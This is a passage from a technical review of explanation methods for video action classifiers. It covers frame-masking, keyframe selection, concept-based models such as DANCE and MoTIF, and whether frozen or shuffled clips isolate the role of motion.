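Price and Damen's experiments illustrate this. One of their two classifiers, TSN, combines scores from individual frames without comparing the frames, yet its frames get Shapley values just as those of the relational classifier TRN do. Some results suggest attention to how an action ends. For "plugging something into something", later frames mattered most for TRN, and these distinguish the action from plugging something in and pulling it right out again. But even here, a single late frame might show whether the plug is still in the socket.

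Most video classifiers require a fixed number of frames, so removing one leaves a gap. Mänttäri and colleagues had already learned a mask over time that filled such gaps with duplicate frames. Price and Damen avoided duplicates because a clip with repeated frames is unlike the training videos and could make the classifier respond in unusual ways. They trained a small network for each sequence length up to eight and averaged over the lengths, which produced a classifier that accepts any number of frames.

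Wijayasingha (2026), in *MoCKEFA*, objects that this explains the new classifier, not the one a person wanted to understand. MoCKEFA keeps the original classifier and fills the gaps with frozen frames. It also scores a few keyframes instead of every frame, since neighbouring frames are often so similar that they split the credit. The objection is fair, but MoCKEFA has its own drawback, since it explains the original classifier's behaviour on unusual input.

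The algorithm uses the classifier to choose the keyframes. It takes the first two frames and tests which of them can better replace both. It then adds the third frame and tests whether that frame or the current keyframe can better replace all three. The group keeps growing until the replacement lowers the classifier's margin (the top class's score minus the average of the next three) by more than a set threshold. Then a new group begins. Each test leaves the rest of the video unchanged so that one group doesn't influence the next.

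On UCF-101, the 3D network R3D needed an average of 4.5 keyframes for its 16-frame clips at one such threshold, and its prediction stayed the same in 98.3% of clips. On Something-Something V2, where movement matters more, a V-JEPA classifier needed 6.4 keyframes at the same threshold, and its prediction stayed the same in 90.5% of clips. Having few keyframes also makes exact Shapley values practical to compute, since five keyframes have only 32 subsets, compared with 65,536 for sixteen frames.

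These results show that many small changes between frames are unnecessary. Wijayasingha also concludes that all the changes the model relies on lie between one keyframe and the next. That doesn't follow, because a classifier may rely on what each keyframe shows rather than on the change between them, as the adding classifier did with the cupboard. MoCKEFA can also display the pixel differences between neighbouring keyframes, which in one example highlight a hand and the object it moves. But these differences come from the video itself, and Wijayasingha leaves it to future work to measure how much each change matters to the classifier.

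### Two masks for one clip

Vasu and colleagues combine a test of regions with a test of frames. Their method takes eight evenly spaced frames and learns two masks while keeping the classifier fixed. It learns the appearance mask $M_a$ on a coarse grid of 32 by 32 cells, then enlarges it to give every pixel in every frame a value between 0 and 1. The motion mask $M_m$ has one value per frame.

At every step, the method first blurs everything outside the appearance mask, using the same formula as STEP. It then replaces each frame whose motion-mask value is 0.5 or less with a copy of the nearest kept frame. The copy comes from the partly blurred clip, so it has the same sharp and blurred regions as its source.

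In one clip from EGTEA Gaze+, a collection of kitchen videos filmed from the cook's point of view, the classifier's prediction was "pour water". The motion mask kept frames 3 and 6, counting from 0, in which a hand works the tap above a pot. The replacement rule then gives the following clip:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
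| Frame shown | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Position 4 is one step from frame 3 and two from frame 6, so it receives frame 3. Position 5 is closer to frame 6, so it receives that frame. The frames that showed the whole sink or the camera turning away are gone, and the only movement left is one jump between positions 4 and 5. If the mask had kept only one frame, every position would have held a copy of it and the clip would have shown no movement.

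More exactly, the method picks the frame $j$ with the greatest weight for position $i$, where the weight grows with the mask value $m_j$ and shrinks with distance:

$$w_{i \to j} \propto m_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{8}\right)$$

Once the mask values are close to 0 or 1, this is the nearest kept frame.

Picking one frame makes it hard to improve the mask by gradients, because a tiny change in a mask value usually leaves the choice as it was, so the gradient is zero. A weighted blend of the candidate frames would have a useful gradient, but it would look like a double exposure. The method therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which gives the classifier the single chosen frame but computes the gradient as if that frame had been a blend. For position 5, the classifier receives only frame 6, but the gradient is computed for a mixture of about 59% frame 6 and 41% frame 3. The method treats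 the 0.5 threshold in the same way, so a mask value of 0.7 counts as 1 when the classifier runs but still has a gradient.

This makes the gradients approximate. Vasu and colleagues prove that the mismatch is small if one candidate has much more weight than the others or if the candidates look alike. They also say in the main text that the mismatch vanishes as the method gradually pushes the mask values towards 0 and 1, but they note in the appendix that this sharpening doesn't act directly on the replacement weights. In the example, frames 3 and 6 already have mask values of 1, and the replacement weights at position 5 are still split 59 to 41. The estimator is a practical way to find a mask, but any mask it finds still has to be tested on the altered clip.

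### What the masks have to satisfy

The method judges a pair of masks by a sum of several terms, which it tries to make as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_{\text{noun}} - \log p_{\text{verb}} + \lambda_A \mathcal{L}_{\text{area}}^{a} + \lambda_M \mathcal{L}_{\text{area}}^{m} + \lambda_S \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} + \lambda_D \mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}}$$

The $\lambda$ values set the weight of each term, and the smoothness term is STEP's ellipsoid. The two logarithms are there to preserve the classifier's original prediction on the altered clip. They come from classifiers with one output for the verb and one for the noun, such as "put down" and "plate". The noun output is meant to guide the appearance mask, and the verb output the motion mask.

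The area terms limit how much each mask can keep. STEP's version penalises a mask for keeping too little as well as too much. Suppose a clip has ten pixels and the budget is four, but two are enough for the prediction. STEP adds a penalty for each of the two missing pixels, which encourages the mask to highlight pixels that aren't necessary for the prediction. Vasu and colleagues penalise only the excess, so the two-pixel mask gets no penalty. With a budget of 53% of the pixels on EGTEA Gaze+, their appearance masks for the convolutional classifier TSM kept an average of 12.4%.

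The separation term deals with highlights that the classifier can't see. If a copy of frame 3 has replaced frame 0, it makes no difference which pixels the appearance mask selects in the original frame 0, and the map could show meaningless highlights there. The term therefore adds a cost wherever the appearance mask is active in a discarded frame:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \operatorname*{average}_{t,\,i,\,j}\Big[\big(1 - M_m(t)\big)\,M_a(t,i,j)\Big]$$

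The average runs over every frame $t$ and every pixel position $(i,j)$. The term discourages such highlights but does not rule them out. In the "pour water" clip, the appearance mask was active in three frames, two of which the motion mask had kept.

The method can reduce the separation term either by clearing the highlights from a discarded frame or by keeping the frame, so the term's weight affects how many frames appear to matter. On Something-Something V2, a very small weight made the motion mask collapse, and the frames it kept were almost never enough to preserve the prediction. Vasu and colleagues chose a weight between the extremes, which is reasonable, but the number of kept frames therefore reflects the tuning as well as the classifier.

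### How separate the two masks are

The method improves on STEP by making the two removals separate. It can blur the court while the serve continues, or stop the serve while the court stays sharp. The masks do well in most deletion tests, but it is less clear that one mask shows how the classifier uses appearance and the other how it uses motion.

One reason is that the noun and verb outputs are both computed from the same clip, altered by both masks, so each output's gradient reaches both masks. Vasu and colleagues measured this leakage on 200 EGTEA clips at the end of the optimisation. They divided the strength of the unintended gradient by that of the intended one, so 0 would mean no leakage. The median ratio was 0.85 for the appearance mask and 1.23 for the motion mask, so in a typical clip the noun's gradient on the motion mask was stronger than the verb's. The mean for the motion mask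 was 5.31, but this mostly reflects clips in which the verb's gradient was almost zero.

Vasu and colleagues acknowledge that these figures don't show a clean separation and suggest blocking the unintended gradients in future work. Using separate noun and verb objectives still has some effect. When they replaced the two with a single blended objective on 50 clips, the motion mask grew by about a third and both masks did worse in deletion tests.

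Blocking the gradients would not guarantee that the motion mask captures motion, because a classifier can predict a verb without using movement. For example, it might predict "cut" from the sight of a knife on a chopping board. The mask would then keep whichever frames show the knife best, which would correctly explain the prediction without identifying any motion.

Many classifiers have only one output. The classes of Something-Something V2, such as pushing something from left to right, don't divide into a verb and a noun, so there is nothing to guide the masks separately. For these classifiers, the method adds a term that rewards a motion mask for resembling the amount of optical flow in each frame:

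$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = 1 - \cos(M_m, \bar{\phi})$$

Here $\bar{\phi}$ lists the strength of the flow in each of the eight frames, scaled so that the largest value is 1. The term pulls the mask towards frames with a lot of visible movement, whether or not the classifier relies on them.

The term affects the motion mask considerably. In a comparison on 50 clips, the mask's correlation with the flow was 0.37 with the term and −0.21 without it. Without the term, the mask tended slightly to keep frames with less movement. The term also increased the share of frames kept from 37.7% to 67.1%. Vasu and colleagues describe it as a pragmatic heuristic and consider their results for two-output classifiers stronger. If the mask for a single-output classifier tends to keep fast-moving frames, that isn't a finding about the classifier, because the method was designed to select them.

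The motion mask also has only one number per frame, so it can show when something important happened but not what moved, and better training can't change this. During a tennis serve, the arm, the racket and the ball all move at once, and perhaps a spectator does too. If the mask keeps the two frames around the moment of contact, it gives all of these the same score. The appearance mask may pick out the racket in those frames, but it selects pixels that need to stay sharp, and a racket may need to stay sharp because of its shape. Even together, the masks can't show that the racket's movement mattered and the ball's did not. The Cardiff group's filter does estimate the importance of motion at each pixel, but it doesn't test that estimate by changing the video.

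### The "wash" audit

The motion mask may be most useful for finding classes that the classifier recognizes from surprisingly few frames. Vasu and colleagues ran their method on 200 EGTEA clips with TSM, grouped the results by predicted verb, and looked for verbs with few kept frames and high confidence. Of these verbs, "wash" had the fewest, with an average of 0.8 kept frames out of eight and an average confidence of about 90%. "Cut" followed with 1.4 frames and "close" with 1.67. Washing is a movement, so one would expect a classifier that had learned it to need several frames. Vasu and colleagues suspect that this one relies on static information such as a sink or running water.

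That suspicion is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Only five clips had the prediction "wash", and they kept four frames in total, so at least one clip kept none. It is unclear what the classifier received for such a clip, because there was no kept frame to copy. Under the published formula, each position would still receive the frame with the greatest weight. If all the mask values were equally low, this would be a neighbouring frame, and the clip could become 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, which would still show nearly all the washing. The learned values may well differ enough for one frame to have the greatest weight at every position, and the software may handle this case separately, but a count of zero doesn't by itself prove that the classifier received a still picture.

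Vasu and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis. To check it, they propose making a frozen clip from the frame where the appearance mask is strongest and seeing whether the classifier still predicts "wash". They also suggest the opposite test, keeping the look of the scene but changing the path of the hands.

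## Explaining with motion and scene concepts instead of heat maps

Even a very precise heat map contains only positions and scores, so it can't show which property made a place matter. This is the strongest argument for the third view, that explanations should be stated in terms of motions, objects and scenes.

Grad-CAM and Saliency Tubes maps of a bench press clip don't distinguish the barbell from its movement. For the same clip, Lee and colleagues list the motions "lowering" and "lifting" and the object "bench". This list would separate motion from objects, provided that each entry measures what its name suggests.

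Using two heat maps instead of one doesn't solve the problem. *Attentive Action and Context Factorization* (Wang, Tran and colleagues, 2019) trained a classifier with one attention map for the action and another for its context. The method pairs each action clip with a "conjugate" clip that has the same context but lacks the action, such as footage from just before or after the action. Training pushes the features under the action map to differ between the two clips and the features under the context map to match. On ActionThread, a collection of clips from TV series, the method raised mean average precision from 46.7% to 55.4%, and the action maps were strongest on people.

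But these maps separate regions, and a person's region includes their clothes and posture as well as their movement. If a handset is visible only while someone picks up a phone, the method could assign it to the action map even if the classifier only recognised its shape. The user also sets roughly how much of each video counts as action (30% is the suggested starting point), so the size of the action region isn't a finding about the classifier.

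### How DANCE builds its concepts

Lee and colleagues call their method DANCE. It is a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first scores a list of concepts people can understand and then has to predict the label from those scores alone. DANCE starts with VideoMAE, a video transformer whose weights stay frozen, which turns a clip into a list of features $x$. A new concept layer turns these features into concept scores, called activations, using separate weights for motion, objects and scenes. A final layer adds up the activations to get a score $s_k$ for each class:

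$$z = \begin{bmatrix} W^{\text{motion}} \\ W^{\text{object}} \\ W^{\text{scene}} \end{bmatrix} x, \qquad s_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\, z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of concept $i$ and $w_{ki}$ is its weight for class $k$. Training favours weights of zero, so that each class depends on only a few concepts.

The motion concepts are short sequences of human poses. Lee and colleagues chose poses over words because people easily recognise a movement such as a twisting torso but struggle to describe it. The method finds these concepts in four steps:

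1. It picks frames where the pixels change sharply and takes a short clip around each one.
2. A pose estimator locates the person's joints in every frame, which gives a moving stick figure. The method discards figures with uncertain joints or sudden jumps.
3. A clustering algorithm groups similar pose sequences from all the training videos. Each group becomes one motion concept, and the sequence closest to its centre serves as its picture.
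4. A training video gets the label for a concept if any of its clips belongs to that group.

The groups have numbers rather than names, so a word such as "lowering" is only a reader's description of the picture.

For objects and scenes, the language model GPT-4o lists the things and places that commonly go with each action. After some filtering, a vision-language model scores how well each phrase matches each training video, and these scores serve as the labels. This avoids annotating the videos by hand, but any mistakes the vision-language model makes about objects or scenes, such as rackets or courts, become part of the training data.

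DANCE then trains the concept layer to predict all these labels, freezes it, and trains the final layer to predict the action.

### One prediction as a sum

Lee and colleagues define a concept's contribution as its activation multiplied by its weight for the predicted class. The table compares two classes for an invented clip of a tennis serve.

| Concept | Type | Activation | Weight for tennis serve | Contribution | Weight for volleyball spike | Contribution |
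|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead arm swing | Motion | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Racket | Object | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Volleyball net | Object | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Tennis court | Scene | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **6.5** | | **4.0** |

The explanation for "tennis serve" would list the arm swing first, because it contributes 3 of the 6.5 units. But the swing also adds 3 units to "volleyball spike", so it doesn't help the classifier choose between the two. The classifier chooses the serve because of the racket and the court. Setting both activations to zero would reduce the serve's score to 3 and change the prediction to a volleyball spike.

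A list of contributions to the predicted class can therefore overstate the role of a motion that several classes share. Lee and colleagues partly address this by showing the weights of similar classes side by side. In their example, a basketball shot and a volleyball set share some motion concepts, while the object "volleyball poles" and subtler differences in motion separate them.

A user can also edit the activations, which is an advantage over a heat map. DANCE misclassified one cricket shot as a table tennis shot, with a large contribution from the scene concept "table tennis club". When Lee and colleagues switched that concept off, the prediction changed to the correct class. Since the final layer receives only the concept activations, this shows that the "table tennis club" activation caused the error, but not what in the video produced that activation.

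### Accuracy and the user study

Lee and colleagues compared DANCE with an ordinary classifier built on the same backbone:

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | DANCE |
|---|---|---|
| KTH | 89.7% | 91.1% |
| Penn Action | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| HAA-100 | 73.5% | 70.7% |
| UCF-101 | 88.4% | 87.5% |

The loss in accuracy is small, at most 2.8 points. Two other concept models, which used GPT-4o's verbal descriptions of motion instead of poses, did worse than DANCE on all four datasets, reaching only 65.3% and 66.5% on HAA-100. This supports using poses, at least for datasets of whole-body actions.

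In one of the user study's two parts, participants watched a video with two explanations, one from DANCE and one from another method, and answered the question "Which explanation helps you better understand why the model predicted the action?" on a five-point scale. The other methods were a model with GPT-4o's concepts, a model with the expert-written attributes that come with UCF-101, and Video Transformer Concept Discovery, which highlights regions. In each of the three comparisons, more than 70% of responses favoured DANCE.

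The other part tested the motion concepts. Lee and colleagues picked one concept at random from each of three models. For each concept, they took the videos where it ranked first and showed participants the six in which it was most active. Participants rated how well the concept matched the motion in the videos. DANCE's pose sequence averaged 4.3 out of 5, and 89.7% of participants gave it a 4 or 5. The expert-written concept averaged 3.4 and GPT-4o's averaged 2.3.

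These are good results for clarity, but Lee and colleagues also describe the explanations as more faithful. The study can't show that, because the participants had no way of knowing what the classifier had used. The rating of matching videos comes closer to testing faithfulness, since the videos were selected using the model's own activations. But with one concept per model and six videos per concept, the videos could easily have shared a setting as well as a movement. The study also left out the methods that try to separate motion within a heat map, such as the Cardiff group's filter.

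### Finding concepts in an existing classifier

DANCE explains only the classifier that it trains. It can't explain a video classifier that a hospital or robot maker already has, even if the two classifiers are equally accurate. But someone choosing a new system can use DANCE itself, and the explanation is then part of the calculation behind the prediction. For an existing system, the concepts have to come from that system's internal activations.

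*Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) introduces Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD), which finds concepts without labels. VTCD divides each video into regions that extend over several frames by grouping positions where the transformer's features are similar. It then clusters the regions from different videos, and each cluster becomes a concept.

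Measuring a concept's importance is harder, because a transformer can often compensate for the loss of a single concept. VTCD therefore hides many randomly chosen concepts at once, repeats this with new selections, typically for 4,000 trials, and scores each concept by the loss of performance in the trials that hid it. When Kowal and colleagues removed concepts from a VideoMAE classifier in order of importance, performance fell much faster with VTCD's ranking than with one based on hiding concepts one at a time.

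For the class "dropping something into something", the most important concept covered the object until the drop, and then both the object and its container. A container detector would presumably have marked the container from the start, so this concept seems to respond to the event. But it could still be detecting static appearance, since a container looks different once something is inside it. VTCD shows the regions, and people have to interpret them. It doesn't sort its concepts into motion and scene, so the ambiguity of the bench press map remains.

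Other methods test an existing classifier for concepts that come with examples. They collect clips of a concept, such as rackets, and train a simple linear classifier to separate the network's activations for these clips from its activations for random ones. The direction that best separates the two groups represents the concept. The concept's score for a class is the share $S$ of that class's clips for which a small step in this direction would raise the class score:

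$$S = \frac{\text{number of clips } v \text{ with } \nabla s_k(v)\cdot d > 0}{\text{number of clips}}$$

Here $d$ is the concept's direction and $\nabla s_k(v)$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations.

In *Spatial-temporal Concept based Explanation of 3D ConvNets*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2022) collected the concept examples automatically by cutting videos into regions and clustering them. They checked the concepts' scores by removing concepts from videos of ten Kinetics-700 classes. Removing the five highest-scoring concepts reduced R3D's accuracy from 75.62% to 24.38%, but removing five random concepts or the five lowest-scoring ones still reduced it to 28.13%. The ranking made a difference of only 3.75 points, so most of the drop came from deleting so much of the video.

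In *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition*, Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024) asked whether a classifier responds to a racket or to a moving racket. For the class "playing tennis", they made two versions of each concept, one that repeated a still image and one that followed the moving object or player. In the last layer they examined in Video Swin, a video transformer, the moving version received all the importance.

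This is one of the few concept tests that directly compare motion with appearance, but it uses a frozen clip as the still version. The direction from "still racket" to "moving racket" may therefore also be the direction from frozen video to normal video, and moving along it might raise the score of almost any action. Checking whether the same direction raises the score for "dining" would help rule this out. The experiment also covered only one class and 30 videos.

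### When each concept matters

DANCE gives one activation per concept for a whole clip, so it can't show when the racket or the swing mattered. *Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoTIF, which divides the video into windows of typically 16 frames and scores every concept in every window. Its concepts are phrases for objects and actions, which a vision-language model proposes from some of the training videos.

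MoTIF then applies attention across time to each concept separately. The score for "bow" in one window can draw on the scores for "bow" in other windows, but not on those for "arrow", so the contribution of "bow" remains identifiable. (Letting the concepts mix raised accuracy by up to 10.1 points on Something-Something V2, so this clarity has a price.) Each window also gets a weight based on its score $s_t$ for the predicted class:

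$$\pi_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}}$$

If three windows have scores of 1, 3 and 2, their weights are about 9%, 67% and 24%, so the explanation would point mainly to the middle window.

The predictions depend heavily on the concepts that MoTIF ranks highest. When Knab and colleagues removed the four most influential concepts on Breakfast, a set of cooking videos, only 2.8% of predictions stayed the same, compared with 90.9% when they removed four random concepts.

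With a recent backbone, MoTIF reached 98.0% on UCF-101 but only 40.4% on Something-Something V2, where VideoMAE V2, an ordinary classifier, reached 76.8%. Verbal concepts evidently still don't capture much of what distinguishes one hand movement from another.

The order of the windows also had little effect on MoTIF's accuracy on real videos. When Knab and colleagues shuffled the windows, accuracy fell from 94.7% to about 94.5% on UCF-101 and from 30.0% to about 27% on Something-Something V2. MoTIF can use order. On artificial sequences whose class depended only on order, shuffling reduced accuracy from 87.0% to 21.1%, about chance. But shuffling leaves the movement inside each window intact, so the small drops on UCF-101 and Something-Something V2 don't show that motion was unimportant.

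Yoshiyama, Wang and Nakashima (2026), in *Drop the Details, Get the Gist*, found something similar with a model that recognises recipes from a sequence of concept scores. Averaging these scores over time lowered accuracy only from 89.5% to 86.0%. They suggest that ingredients and utensils often identify the recipe by themselves.

### Does a motion concept measure motion?

Pose sequences describe only visible human bodies, so they can't represent the flight of a ball, water running from a tap or a plate moving towards a table. Kitchen videos filmed from the cook's point of view may show little more than hands, and the standard set of 17 body points has no fingers. DANCE can add "ball" or "plate" as an object concept, but that records the object's presence, not its movement. Earlier results from Wang and colleagues suggest that looking only at the body can make classification worse. On Hollywood2,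 a set of film clips, using only the features around people's joints lowered mean average precision from 55.3% to 49.4%.

A more serious objection applies even when the tennis player is clearly visible. DANCE's motion labels come from joint positions, so they contain no background, but DANCE uses the pose estimator only to create these labels for training. It computes the motion activations from VideoMAE's features, which describe the whole video. If nearly all the training videos with an overhead arm swing show a tennis court, the concept layer can predict the "arm swing" label quite well by detecting courts. The explanation would then show a swinging stick figure even though the concept layer had detected a court.

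Concept scores can carry information beyond their intended meaning. Researchers call this leakage, and it is a known problem in concept models for images. *Intervenable Concept Dynamics for Video Activity Forecasting* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), which extends the approach to predicting future activities, also warns about it.

Some versions of MoTIF use an image model that receives one frame from each window. In one example, the concepts "bow", "mount" and "shoot" support the prediction for a clip of archery. "Shoot" suggests movement, but its score in each window comes from a single frame, so it doesn't measure motion.

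Concepts based on posture can also work about as well as concepts based on movement. *PCBEAR* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a forerunner of DANCE from the same group, compared concepts based on single poses with concepts based on pose sequences. On Penn Action, the best versions reached 97.84% with single poses and 97.90% with sequences. On HAA-49, which covers 49 human actions, they reached 82.65% and 83.90%. When each used 300 concepts on HAA-49, single poses did better, with 81.12% against 78.73%. The comparison can't show that posture alone was enough, because the single-pose scores also came from features of the whole video, which may have included information about movement.

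A motion concept therefore needs its own test. The activation of an arm-swing concept, for example, should stay about the same when the background changes and fall when the movement stops. None of these papers appears to report both measurements for its motion concepts across a dataset, but Lee and colleagues ran two experiments that come close.

DANCE recognised a full-body bow in one video, but when the video was played backwards, it predicted a burpee and listed motions like standing up. The PCBEAR paper gives a similar example, in which a reversed "clean and jerk" was classified as a squat. Reversal keeps every frame, so neither the background nor any single posture can explain the change. This is good evidence that these predictions depended on frame order, but it comes from only one clip for each model.

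The other experiment used UCF-101-SCUBA, a version of UCF-101 with altered backgrounds. A suitable motion concept was active in the volleyball spiking videos, but its weight for that class was zero, so the classifier, trained on ordinary UCF-101, did not use it to recognise a volleyball spike. Lee and colleagues changed the weight to 1, which corrected 98 predictions and introduced one new error. Because the change helped so much, the concept must have responded to something other than the original background. It may still have responded to the player's posture, since the person remained in the video.

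## Does freezing frames remove only motion?

Freezing a clip removes its motion, but it also deletes whatever else the replaced frames showed and produces a kind of video that may be absent from the classifier's training data. The Cardiff group's subtraction method and the motion mask of Vasu and colleagues both rely on frozen clips. They assume that repeating a frame removes only motion, so that any change in the result is due to motion.

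### The pull-up clip

Hiley and colleagues froze four frames of their pull-up clip, one at a time, and recorded C3D's predictions. C3D had correctly predicted pull-ups for the whole clip. It predicted wall push-ups for the 1st frame alone, a golf swing for the 6th, and a clean and jerk (a weightlifter raising a barbell overhead) for the 10th and 16th.

These errors would be expected if C3D recognised pull-ups by the rise and fall of the body. Without that movement, a man with his hands on a bar could easily look like a weightlifter. The golf swing is harder to explain this way. The man, the bar and the background are the same throughout, yet four frames produced three different predictions, which suggests that C3D responds erratically to frozen video. C3D's kernels span three frames from the first layer onwards. In real footage, consecutive frames differ because bodies sway, cameras shake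 and compression slightly alters the pixels, but in a frozen clip they are identical.

The predictions fit both explanations, so we can't tell from them how much each contributes. The Cardiff group itself later concluded that explanations based on frozen clips can't be trusted. In their 2020 paper, Hiley and colleagues objected that the model has not seen such inputs before.

A classifier's response to a frozen clip is still real behaviour. Videos sometimes freeze while buffering, so *Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (2022) includes random freezing among its tests. But the benchmark also treats freezing as a departure from the training data, so a lower score isn't necessarily caused by the loss of motion.

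A check for smoothness won't reveal the problem either. *Generative Action Tell-Tales* (2025) introduces a measure of how smoothly people move in generated videos. Shuffling or reversing part of a clip worsened its score, but replacing part of it with copies of the first frame did not, because there is almost no difference between neighbouring copies.

### What the replaced frames showed

Suppose a clip of a tennis serve has eight frames and the ball is visible in only one. One classifier scores each frame separately for "tennis serve", giving 10 to the frame with the ball and 2 to each of the others, then averages the scores. A second classifier takes the highest of the same scores. Neither compares frames, so neither can use motion.

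| Clip | Averaging classifier | Highest-score classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 10 |
| Shuffled or reversed | 3 | 10 |
| Frozen on a frame without the ball | 2 | 2 |
| Frozen on the frame with the ball | 10 | 10 |
| Mean of all eight frozen clips | 3 | 3 |

Freezing a frame without the ball lowers both scores, even though neither depended on motion. Shuffling or reversing the frames leaves the scores unchanged because the ball still appears.

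One could freeze each frame in turn and average the resulting scores. This preserves the averaging classifier's score of 3 but lowers the other classifier's score from 10 to 3, a drop that looks like a large effect of motion. Freezing only the best frame keeps that classifier's score at 10 but raises the averaging classifier's score from 3 to 10. The right correction depends on how the classifier combines its frames, and often nobody knows that in advance.

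### Putting movement back

In *What Makes a Video a Video* (2018), Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues identified both problems and tried to correct for them. When they tested C3D on 16-frame clips, repeating a single frame reduced its accuracy from 79% to 54% on UCF-101 and from 47% to 31% on Kinetics. They then asked how much of this loss was due to missing motion.

To make the input more familiar, they trained a generator, a network that turns one or more frames into a full clip with invented movement. The generator learned to produce clips that caused activations in each layer of C3D similar to those caused by the original video, without having to match the original pixels. It received no action labels, and at test time its only input from a clip was the frame it had to animate.

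To avoid losing important content, they also tried different frames from the clip and kept the one for which C3D was most confident, whatever class it predicted. This selection can't use motion because they tested each frame separately.

| Accuracy lost, in percentage points | UCF-101 | Kinetics |
|---|---|---|
| One frame repeated | about 25 | about 15 |
| One frame with generated movement | about 9 | about 9 |
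| Best frame with generated movement | about 6 | about 5 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the 16 points the generator recovered on UCF-101 to the unfamiliarity of frozen clips. They treat the remaining 6 points, and the 5 on Kinetics, as an upper bound on the effect of motion. For around 40% of UCF-101 classes and 35% of Kinetics classes, accuracy came within one point of the original. Accuracy depended least on the clip's own motion for walking a dog and playing paintball. It depended most on that motion for push-ups and juggling, even though the two corrections had already raised their accuracy by 25 and 17 points.

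There is good evidence that frozen clips exaggerate the role of motion, but it doesn't establish the upper bound, because the generator puts movement back into the clip. If the generator can predict from a still image that someone doing push-ups will move up and down, C3D may use that predicted movement to classify the clip. C3D would then still depend on motion, and the 6 points would measure only what the real movement added to the prediction. The training makes this more likely, since some of the activations that the generator learned to reproduce may respond to movement. The generator can also produce the wrong movement, as it did for yawning, which would make real motion look more important than it was.

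The true effect of motion on C3D's accuracy therefore probably lies between the two estimates, 6 to 25 points on UCF-101 and 5 to 15 points on Kinetics.

Choosing the best frame can also inflate the results. When Huang and colleagues used the correct label to choose frames, single frames with generated movement beat the original clips by 11 points on Kinetics. They saw nothing special in the chosen frames and suggested a link to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that mislead a network.

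Freezing had a similar effect on several later convolutional networks. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, took 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that I3D, SlowFast, ir-CSN and X3D had all classified correctly. They froze each video on every possible frame in turn, and the networks were still right between 62.3% and 69.4% of the time. These networks can therefore recognise many actions from a single frame, but their errors, about a third of the results, could have any of the causes above.

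### Alternatives to freezing

Each way of altering a clip keeps some properties and changes others:

| Change | Set of frames | Order | Speed | Look of each frame | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing one frame | One remains | None left | Zero | Kept | Unnatural stillness |
| Shuffling | Kept | Lost | Irregular | Kept | Sudden jumps |
| Reversing | Kept | Reversed | Kept | Kept | May show another action |
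| Blank frames in gaps | Some lost | Kept for the rest | Interrupted | Lost in the gaps | Flashes |
| Blending frames | Mixed together | Partly kept | Unclear | Changed | Double exposures |
| Interpolation | Some replaced by estimates | Kept | Roughly kept | Roughly kept | Can restore what was removed |
| Generated movement | One real, the rest invented | Invented | Invented | Roughly kept | Can add new evidence |
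| Restyling the video | All replaced | Kept | Kept | Changed | Unfamiliar textures |

**Shuffling** has the advantage of keeping every frame, but it can leave some temporal information. *Only Time Can Tell* (Sevilla Lara, 2021) uses it to find actions for which time matters, on the grounds that it removes this information. Hwang and colleagues tested this by training a small 3D network on artificial eight-frame videos in which an object moved in one of eight directions, with the object and background chosen at random. After complete shuffling, the network still identified the direction correctly 28.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

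They suggest that shuffling leaves some neighbouring frames in a consistent order by chance, and they found that real videos with more such runs were easier to recognise. For the artificial videos, a simpler explanation may be that the object's positions still lie along a line after shuffling, so a network could tell horizontal from vertical movement without knowing which way the object went. If the eight directions form four opposite pairs, identifying the line alone could give up to 50% accuracy.

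Shuffling frames can also create movement. Vasu and colleagues rejected it partly because it produces false trajectories. In a shuffled clip of a tennis serve, for example, the ball may jump back and forth across the court, so the clip still has a lot of motion, but not the motion of a serve.

Reversing a clip keeps every frame and the size of each change between neighbouring frames. If a model encodes each frame separately, reversal only rearranges the encodings, as Kim and colleagues point out. A classifier that averages these encodings must then give exactly the same score, so any change in the score shows that a classifier is sensitive to order.

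A lack of change shows much less. In *Interpreting video features*, Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020) reversed whole test videos and measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. I3D's score fell from 0.43 to 0.09 on Something-Something, but only from 0.86 to 0.80 on KTH, a set of six actions such as waving, clapping and running. They suggest that the KTH actions have distinctive spatial features. But waving and clapping also look much the same backwards, so a network could recognise them entirely by their movement and still score almost as well on the reversed videos.

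*Dancing Stick Figures* (2026), which introduces a dataset for training video generators, compares several of these changes on the same 64-frame clips. Freezing reduced all of the paper's motion signals to zero, while reversal left the time-symmetric ones unchanged. In a learned feature space, the median distance between an altered clip and its original was 29.09 for freezing, 27.52 for shuffling and 9.34 for reversal. Looping the first eight frames gave 28.46, nearly as much as freezing, even though a loop still contains movement. This distance is therefore a poor guide to how much motion is missing.

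### Filling a gap

Wijayasingha compared several ways to fill the gap that MoCKEFA leaves when it removes frames. He started with clips that the method had already reduced to repeated keyframes, removed one random group of frames from each, filled the gap and measured how far the model's internal features moved from the original. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ; lower means closer.

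| What fills the gap | UCF-101 | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preceding frame | 0.0418 | 0.0140 |
| Following frame | 0.0416 | 0.0132 |
| Half of each | 0.0414 | 0.0137 |
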